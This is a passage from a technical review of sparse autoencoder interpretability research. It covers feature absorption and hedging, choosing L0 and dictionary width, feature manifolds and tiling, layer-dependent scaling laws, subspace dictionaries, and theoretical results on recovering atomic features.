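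One of the better latents, from an SAE with an L0 of 59, detects words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. It activates on most of these words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

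Experiments showed that the model uses this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while switching off any other latent had little effect. After the part of the "short" latent's direction that lies along the probe was removed, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The later layers were therefore getting the first letter from a latent that most people would label "short".

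To measure how often this happens, the researchers defined an absorption rate, which they calculated in four steps:

1. For each letter, find the latents that together detect it. A further latent counts only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting, such as one latent for a capital L and another for a small one.
2. Collect the words on which all these latents are silent but the probe is right.
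3. For each such word, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied a great deal between letters and showed no obvious trend across layers. They concluded that adjusting width or sparsity may reduce absorption but won't remove it.

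The rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorption. It also can't cover Gemma 2 2B from about layer 18 onward, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

A more serious limitation is that all of this evidence concerns spelling. First letters are an extreme case of a parent feature, with thousands of words as children, and a more abstract concept may be absorbed less. But the mechanism needs only a general feature and a specific one that occur together, which is common in language. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds some causal evidence by showing that disrupting co-occurrence patterns in the training text consistently reduced absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160m.

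### Narrow dictionaries mix features together

Wider dictionaries absorb more, but *Feature Hedging* argues that narrow ones corrupt their latents as well as covering fewer concepts. When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, training mixes a little of that feature into the latents for features correlated with it. This conflicts with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a small dictionary is a summary that loses only detail.

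The reason is in the reconstruction error, and a dictionary with a single latent is enough to show it. Take the parent and child from before, with the parent alone in 20% of inputs and both together in 5%. Let the latent's direction be $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, so that $\theta = 0$ gives the pure parent. If the latent takes the best possible value on each input, it leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present. On average this is

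$$E(\theta) = 0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that points exactly along the parent feature has an error of 0.05. Tilting it 13 degrees toward the child gives the minimum error, about 0.038. The latent then contains roughly a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, the same proportion Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found when they trained a one-latent SAE with these probabilities. A small enough tilt always helps, because the reduction in error on inputs with both features grows in proportion to the angle, while the added error on the other inputs grows only with its square.

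A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. The child never occurs without the parent, so including some of it doesn't make the latent active more often. If the features are correlated but the child can occur without the parent, a strong penalty can restore the correct latent. When two features tend to avoid each other, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't fix this. In these last two cases, an SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both correctly.

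Negative mixtures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a small dictionary is a summary. A latent that combines "apple" and "pear" could stand for fruit, but a latent that represents one subject minus a little of several unrelated ones doesn't stand for any broader concept.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had contained pieces of the newly covered features, training should remove those pieces, shifting the old decoder directions along the new ones. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected along random directions.

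They did this on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse in the narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at the largest width. In one case they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

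Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks. Architectures that prevent absorption by training small dictionaries inside large ones have the same trade-off. These measurements don't identify a width at which both problems disappear.

### When L0 is too low or too high

Hedging occurs because a feature has no latent, and the same thing can happen when its latent isn't allowed to be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 therefore has a correct value. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of taste, trading sparsity against accuracy.

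Their smallest experiment has five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. One of the five is positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then initialized a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired some of the feature they correlate with. When the correlations were negative, they acquired a negative amount of it.

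In a larger experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were damaged most. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures of features, though many latents were still correct. It learned mixtures because it had more active latents than it needed and could reach the same activation in several ways.

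A low L0 is so damaging because mixing features lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the 50 true features and restricted it to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, whose latents mixed features. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. The argument resembles the one for a single latent. If two features are present and only one latent may be active, tilting that latent slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error.

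This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lower curve. Below the true L0, an incorrect dictionary would score better on such a plot than the correct one.

In a real model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed a measure that needs only the decoder directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

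$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the coloured shapes example, the six separate latents are perpendicular, so they score 0. Among the nine compounds, half of the pairs share a colour or a shape and have a similarity of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25. To find the best L0, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest score. In the experiment with 50 features, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

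Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 of roughly 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, where each classifier can read only a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for larger models, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

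There is strong evidence from a theorem, the artificial data and the benchmark that L0 can be too low. The evidence for a single correct value is weaker. For one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single setting suits them all. In the first-letter experiment, the Gemma Scope SAEs had their cleanest first-letter latents at a different L0, about 25 to 100 depending on the layer, and the best value also varied from letter to letter.

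There is also a conceptual difficulty, because the true L0 in the artificial data depends on the experimenters' list of features. If they had listed "blue square" as one feature instead of two, the true value would have been lower. Using $c_{\text{dec}}$ on a real model assumes that its features are nearly perpendicular, which favours separate parts over compounds. This is reasonable under superposition, but if the model has related features with similar directions, the dictionary may score low without having found them.

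### When one shared latent is cheaper than several specific ones

Pressure for sparsity can produce broader latents as well as narrower ones. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated when the broader ones form. Child features lose their own latents and collapse into a shared direction for the parent. They call this absorption, but Chanin and colleagues use the term for nearly the opposite in *A is for Absorption*, where a child's latent takes over some of the parent's cases and the parent's latent goes silent on them.

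Suppose that "apple", "banana" and "pear" share a parent direction $v$ for "fruit". Each child's direction is $v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is what distinguishes that fruit from the others and $\alpha$ is the size of the difference. All the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $v$ and the $r_i$ have length one. A text that mentions $k$ of the fruits gives the activation

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i$$

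where the sum runs over the fruits it mentions. The cost is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its value. There are two simple ways to represent the text:

- **A latent for each child.** All $k$ are active and the reconstruction is exact, so the cost is $\lambda k$.
- **One latent for the parent.** It reconstructs $kv$ and loses every difference, so the cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$.

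Setting the two costs equal gives $\lambda(k-1) = \alpha^2 k$, and therefore a boundary at

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Above this value of $\lambda$, a single parent latent gives a lower loss than separate child latents. With three fruits and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.375. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.9 with the child latents and 1.05 with the parent, so each fruit keeps its own latent. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so a single "fruit" latent replaces them.

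The formula also helps to reconcile the two kinds of absorption. When only one child is present, $k - 1$ is zero, and no penalty is high enough to make the objective favor the parent. The objective therefore favors the specific latent for the word "short", since a token is only one word. It can favor a shared latent only where several children tend to occur in the same activation. So the level of detail depends partly on how often related concepts occur together, which is a property of the text as well as of the model.

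Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. The observed crossover was always within about 5% of the prediction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test calculated the loss of the same two strategies on random samples and did not train an SAE. When they trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, the crossover was within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of them. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences, a mixed solution that the formula leaves out.

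Their first attempt on Pythia-160m failed. They had preregistered a test that looked at which latent was most active for each word, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that records which words are kinds of which others. The theory predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the calculated boundary, but they found +0.41, which they traced mainly to differences in family size.

Another measure, developed on the same 50 families, compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match each family's parent with how closely they match its children. The measure was fixed before being applied to new families. With family size held constant, the correlations on the new families were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. In 500 draws, families of randomly chosen words never produced correlations as strong.

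The second result is fairly convincing evidence that these dictionaries reflect real word families, since the test used new families and a fixed method. It is weaker evidence for the formula. With family size held constant, the calculated boundary depends only on $\alpha^2$, so the correlation mainly shows that the parent's direction is more prominent when a family's members differ less, which many theories would predict. The researchers also had to use the number of words in a family in place of $k$, and they tested the new measure on only one small model.

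### Judging size and sparsity together

A dictionary size can't be right or wrong by itself, because the latents a dictionary learns also depend on L0. With the coloured shapes, six latents are enough if two may be active at once. If only one may be active ($k = 1$), six latents lose half of every input and nine are better. Someone who compared the two sizes only at $k = 1$ would conclude that the model has nine features.

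The right L0 may also depend on a dictionary's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data that narrower dictionaries need a lower L0, which makes sense because fewer of their features will be present in any one input. Comparing dictionaries of different widths at the same L0 can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

This complicates the evidence against canonical units. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues had roughly the same L0 despite their very different sizes. If the larger ones needed a higher L0, some of their compounds may come from excessive sparsity rather than size. Nobody has established the right L0 for that layer of GPT-2, so we can't tell how many. Testing this would require training dictionaries of each size at several L0 values and checking whether the compounds disappear. Even then, L0 would be a crude measure of a description's complexity,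 because it counts an active latent the same whether it was picked from a thousand latents or a million. Some researchers count bits instead for this reason.

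## Concepts that vary continuously

Temperature varies continuously, so it has no separate parts in the way that a blue square has a colour and a shape. A dictionary that gives the blue square a single latent has missed a real division, but no boundary between 60, 61 and 75 degrees is more natural than another. If a model represents temperature along a curve, a dictionary can cut the curve into two pieces or two hundred, and nothing about temperature makes one number better than the other.

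Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found several in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model. They gave it sentences that differed in a single quantity, such as the temperature outside, and plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most. Days of the week lay on a circle, years on a helix, and colours on a curved surface. These shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly.

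### Covering a circle with latents

An SAE can use many latents to represent a manifold even when a few would reconstruct it exactly. For example, four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one, so more latents can't improve accuracy. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such points, using an L1 penalty, and found that the extra latents still lowered the loss slightly. Each latent fires on its own arc of the circle, and the arcs get shorter as the dictionary grows, which is called tiling. The loss didn't level off until there were dozens of latents.

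The penalty explains the gain, just as it favoured a single latent for the blue square. With four latents, the values for the point halfway between "right" and "up" add up to 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would need only 1. If the latents are evenly spaced at an angle $\delta$ and an ideal encoder gives them the best values for an exact reconstruction, the average total is

$$\frac{2\tan(\delta/2)}{\delta}$$

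This comes to 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Doubling from four latents to eight gives most of the gain, but each further latent still helps a little. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that, for points spread evenly over a sphere, adding a direction can lower the L1 loss even when the existing directions already allow exact reconstruction.

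A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but it may have too few active latents. If only one latent may be active, it has to approximate every point on its arc, and the worst error is 0.71 with four latents and 0.13 with 24. Halving the error takes about twice as many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that for a feature that fills a $d$-dimensional subspace, with at most $k < d$ latents active at once, the number of directions needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

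$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

With five dimensions and one active latent, the exponent is 4, so halving the error multiplies this bound by 16. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the number of pieces stops growing, because $d$ directions (or $2d$, if latents can't be negative) can reconstruct the whole subspace exactly. The number of pieces therefore depends on L0 and on the error the researcher will accept.

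### How manifolds compete with rare features

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so those that tile a common manifold are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues studied this trade-off with a model that Brill (2024) had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Absorption violates these assumptions, as they acknowledge, but with them the loss becomes a simple sum. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, training has to minimise

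$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it occurs and $N$ is the dictionary size.

Suppose first that every feature is discrete, meaning it is either present at full strength or absent. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, and a feature with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. Each new latent therefore goes to the most frequent feature that doesn't have one yet, and $N$ latents cover exactly $N$ features. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that more frequent concepts were more likely to have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

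For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls gradually, as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. They also assume that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall quickly from common to rare features, and a large $\beta$ means that a few latents are enough to cover a manifold. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss, so an extra latent must be worth the same everywhere. This gives

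$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

What happens as the dictionary grows depends on which of the two numbers is larger:

| | Features found | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta > \alpha$ | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |

When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, manifolds fill up quickly and most of the added latents represent new features. When it is smaller, common manifolds keep taking up latents, and the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large represents only about 5.4 times as many features.

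A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold and all others are discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all tiled the manifold. Estimating the number of features from the number of live latents would be off by a factor of more than 30.

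### Which case applies to real models

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model's features. To roughly estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. The SAEs could use a great many latents to represent a hollow sphere. For higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was only about 0.05.

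When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the best argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

A likely reason for the early levelling off is that these encoders use thresholds. A latent fires only when an activation's component along its direction exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a latent fires on points within 37 degrees of its direction at a distance of 0.5 from the centre, but within 78 degrees at a distance of 2. No threshold gives a short arc at every distance. A TopK encoder instead fires the latents that rank highest, and moving a point farther from the centre doesn't change the ranking. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU encoders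 and a variant called JumpReLU, which also uses thresholds, so their reassuring result may not hold for TopK.

Their estimates of $\alpha$ are even less certain. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the latents' frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But frequencies in their model fall with an exponent of $1 + \alpha$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. Absorption and tiling also distort these frequencies. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

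There is some direct evidence against extreme crowding. If thousands of latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found few. In one of these SAEs, all the nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.97 were dead latents. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE for an image model, Inception-v1, but these may be plain copies, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent.

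### Capture and tiling in a language model

A dictionary can tile a manifold with latents whose directions are not close together. For example, seven latents are enough to give each day of the week its own. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents fire at which points on a manifold. They say that an SAE captures a manifold when a small, fixed group of latents spans its subspace and reconstructs every point on it. The alternative is tiling, which can take the form of shattering, where separate latents cover separate regions, or dilution, where many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the manifold.

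They tested these ideas on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. Each activation contained four of them. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the manifolds best when $k$ was about 4. As $k$ increased beyond that, more redundant latents fired on each point. Capture was also worse when $k$ was 3, but they tried no lower values, so there is limited evidence that capture gets worse below 4.

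The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the selected group could reconstruct. On average across manifolds and designs, reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that capture would need, a pattern called dilution.

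Individual latents tiled the manifold, each responding to one region. On the manifold for days of the week, different latents responded to different days. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. These latents are easy to understand, and someone who wants to detect mentions of Monday may prefer them to a circle representing the whole week. But a set of seven day latents leaves out the fact that Monday is next to Tuesday and far from Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why changing a single latent often fails to steer a model, since the change pushes the activation off the manifold.

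Grouping latents after training can recover the shape. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of the other latents. It correctly grouped the latents for temperature, colour and political bias, and it also revealed a manifold for the uncertainty of scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. Comparing decoder directions did not reveal the groups. The researchers regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several manifolds blur the groups.

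### Scaling laws that differ between layers

If curved shapes are hard to build from straight directions, the benefit of a larger dictionary should depend on the shape of the activations. Gao and colleagues had fitted a scaling law for the reconstruction error at one layer of GPT-4:

$$L(N,k) = A(k)\,N^{-s(k)} + B(k)$$

The exponent $s$ measures how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and $B$ is a lower bound on the error of any dictionary with $k$ active latents. At $k = 50$ the exponent was 0.181, so doubling the dictionary removed about 12% of the error above $B$.

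In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted such laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had SAEs of only two common sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so they left the floor out of the main fits. The exponent varied widely between layers and dipped in the middle of each model. They compared the exponent with measures of the cloud of activations at each layer, mainly its curvature and its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a point can move within the cloud. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one.

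Geometry changes steadily with depth, so it might predict the exponents only because it tracks a layer's position. To check this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variation in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The best formula based on depth alone did worse than guessing the average in the smaller model and explained 18% of the variation in the larger one.

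They separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature by training SAEs of 256 to 4,096 latents with $k = 32$ on 150 artificial manifolds. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAEs grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. This makes sense because a sum of a few directions lies in a flat space, which can approximate a curved surface only over a short distance. At the six Gemma layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate an error floor, the more curved layers also had higher floors.

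The Gemma results come from a single family of models, and the largest SAEs had only about a quarter of the training they probably needed, which affects the fitted exponents. The measurements also describe a layer's activations as a whole, so they don't show that any particular concept is curved. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about interpreting a flattening loss curve, which could mean either that the dictionary has found most of the features or that the layer is too curved for straight directions to reduce the loss much further.

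### Subspaces instead of directions

On a manifold, the number of latents depends on the budget, the sparsity setting and the accuracy required, not on the number of parts in the concept. The plane that contains the circle of weekdays is the same whether four or 24 latents cover the circle, so the subspace is a better candidate for the unit of decomposition than the individual latent. Bhalla and colleagues also report that SAEs of different designs agreed on the shape of a manifold even when their individual latents differed.

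Several research teams have built dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version, the encoder selects a few groups of directions, and all the directions in a selected group can be active together. In Mistral-7B, the 12 most important SAE latents for the names of months made up 28% of the response among the latents the researchers selected for months. In the new dictionary, two groups made up 67% of the corresponding response, and one of them represented all 12 months in a ring in calendar order. A group has several directions, so it naturally covers more than a single latent does. In GPT-2, with matched budgets, the method also reduced absorption, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

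Researchers also have to choose the size of a subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) allows each entry, called a block, several dimensions and measures how many it uses. The average was about three in the vision model DINOv3. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested such blocks on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. The best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variation on average, compared with 36% for SAE latents and 65% for groups of latents.

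But some features were still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When blocks were too large for their features, up to three unrelated straight features shared one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each feature could have a block of the right size, but every training method they tried failed. They calculated that the correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Training didn't reach it because a feature in the wrong block could move only if the loss first went up.

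## Is there a unique set of features to recover?

Much of what a model represents may divide into a natural number of pieces, even though a circle of weekdays does not. Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that language models build their representations from indivisible parts, and that an SAE with the right size and sparsity would find them. They accept that latents split and vanish as dictionaries grow, but argue that this is exactly what we should expect if a model has a true list of features and the dictionaries are too small or too sparse to hold it.

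### The atomic postulate

The argument starts from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. An activation is again a sum of directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, each multiplied by a strength $z_1, \dots, z_M$. Peng and colleagues call these directions atoms. Each atom has length one, and the strengths are never negative, with at most $K$ above zero. $M$ corresponds to dictionary size and $K$ to L0, except that $K$ is a maximum and L0 is an average.

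The atoms must also be distinct enough to tell apart. For any list $v$ of $M$ numbers with at most $2K$ of them non-zero, the postulate requires that

$$\lVert v_1 a_1 + \dots + v_M a_M \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. Suppose an activation had two descriptions, each with at most $K$ atoms. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2K$ atoms that adds up to zero, which the inequality allows only if the two descriptions are identical. So anyone who knew the atoms could work out which ones were active. The harder problem is whether the activations determine the atoms.

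### A smaller dictionary needs twice as many active latents

Imagine a rival dictionary with $m$ latents, at most $k$ of them active at once, that satisfies the same inequality and reproduces every activation exactly. Under a condition on the inputs, Peng and colleagues proved that:

- $k$ can't be smaller than $K$, however large the rival is.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order.
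- If $m < M$, then $k$ is at least $2K$.

For example, if a model has a million atoms and uses at most 50 at once, an exact dictionary with 999,999 latents needs at least 100 active latents on some input.

The proof starts with the inputs that use one particular set of $K$ atoms. As the atoms' strengths vary, the activations spread out in $K$ dimensions. Any $k$ of the rival's latents can only reach a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, and there are finitely many ways to choose them. If $k$ were less than $K$, these flat spaces couldn't contain all the activations, just as finitely many lines can't fill a plane. So one set of latents must reproduce everything the $K$ atoms can, which takes at least $K$ latents.

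For smaller dictionaries, the proof links each atom to the latents that reconstruct it. If $k$ is below $2K$, each atom can be paired with a different one of its linked latents. The rival dictionary therefore has at least $M$ latents, so it isn't smaller.

Doubling is only the minimum. For almost every choice of atoms in a space of $d$ dimensions, a smaller dictionary with more than $d$ latents needs

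$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}$$

In 3,072 dimensions, leaving out 10% of the latents would therefore require at least 309 active latents on some input.

If the postulate and the condition hold, the correct size can be defined without reference to human concepts or a task. It is the size at which removing even one latent at least doubles the number of latents needed to represent some input. Researchers can't look for this size directly, because real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly.

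### Features that are only on or off

Peng and colleagues call their condition on the inputs richness. For every set of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that use exactly those atoms, and the atoms' strengths must vary enough across these inputs that no finite number of lower-dimensional flat spaces contains them all. The strengths can be statistically dependent, but they must be able to vary separately.

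This excludes features that are only on or off, like the colours and shapes in the earlier example. In that example, the nine compounds gave an exact representation with one active latent, while the six separate parts needed two. Without the exclusion, this would contradict the theorem. Features with a few fixed levels cause the same problem, though they require more compounds.

Some features may well be on-off, such as whether a word starts with S. Even these probably vary a little in a real model, but slight variation helps separate them only if the reconstruction must be exact. If a blue square's activation is $1.1b + 0.9s$, the compound latent leaves a squared error of 0.02 out of a squared length of 2.02, or about 1%. Training would still favor the compound latent, because having one fewer active latent outweighs so small an error.

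The requirement that every set of $K$ atoms occurs is also unrealistic. A text is rarely in both French and Korean, and with a million atoms and $K = 32$ there would be more than $10^{150}$ sets. But the theory's claims about trained SAEs don't need this part of the condition.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Even the largest SAE may be far smaller than $M$, so Peng and colleagues need a result for dictionaries that are too small to be exact. Their recovery principle covers any dictionary of $m$ latents whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size, provided that it may use $K$ latents at once. Number the atoms from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active. The dictionary recovers atom $i$, approximately, if

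$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit, and the constant $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common atoms.

The reason is that a dictionary made of the $m$ most common atoms makes errors only when a rarer atom appears, so the lowest possible error is at most proportional to the sum. If a trained dictionary badly misrepresented an atom whose frequency was much larger than this sum, the error from that atom alone would exceed the dictionary's total error.

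The principle requires each atom to occur reasonably often without any given other atom, since nobody could separate two that always appear together. Not every combination of atoms has to occur, but the strengths of the active atoms must spread over the whole range of combinations of strengths, which excludes on-off features.

The number of atoms this guarantees is small. Suppose that frequencies fall as $i^{-2}$, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. In the same units, the frequencies beyond $m$ add up to about $1/m$, and the condition becomes

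$$i \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

For 131,072 latents, the square root of $m$ is about 362. Ignoring the constant $C$, the guarantee therefore covers on the order of 360 atoms, less than 0.3% of the dictionary, and doubling that number takes four times as many latents. However, the proof's formulas give a $C$ above $10^{180}$ for $K = 8$, so the theorem describes how recovery grows but guarantees nothing at any practical size.

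The guarantee also requires frequencies to fall faster than $1/i$. Under Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues tentatively used to explain which concepts had latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, frequencies fall at exactly that rate. The rare atoms together can then outweigh any single common one, however large the dictionary is.

Peng and colleagues simulated activations in 512 dimensions, each combining eight of 4,096 known atoms, and trained TopK SAEs of increasing size on them. The SAEs recovered a far larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees, even when the number of active latents wasn't exactly right. The guarantee is therefore probably weak because the proof has to hold for every dictionary with a low enough error, including ones that training would never produce. But the simulated strengths were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so the simulations didn't test the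 on-off case either.

### Parents that disappear and return

A child feature never occurs without its parent, which violates the requirement that atoms occur apart. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a separate version of the result for families of one parent and two children, where the parent always occurs with exactly one child. This version has the same form as before, but with a third of the dictionary size in place of $m$, because each family needs three latents. A large enough dictionary should then contain one latent that is active whenever the parent is, and one for each child.

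This version recovers when the atoms are active but not their exact directions. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, a parent $i$ and child $j$ satisfy

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a different direction for the child, but each latent is still active on the same inputs. Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$, where the parent's latent loses strength when the child is present. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the child can be much stronger than the parent, so a negative $\lambda$ would sometimes push the parent's value below zero, which isn't allowed. If "short" and "starts with S" always have the same strength, that assumption fails and the theorem no longer rules out absorption.

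The hierarchical theorem suggests that, as a dictionary grows and its latents split, the parent feature should disappear at medium sizes and return at large ones. Suppose a model represents a text about a cat as "pet" plus "cat", and a text about a dog as "pet" plus "dog". A dictionary with one latent for this family does best with a mixture of all three directions, which is active for both animals. With two latents, it can use "pet cat" and "pet dog", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can have "pet", "cat" and "dog".

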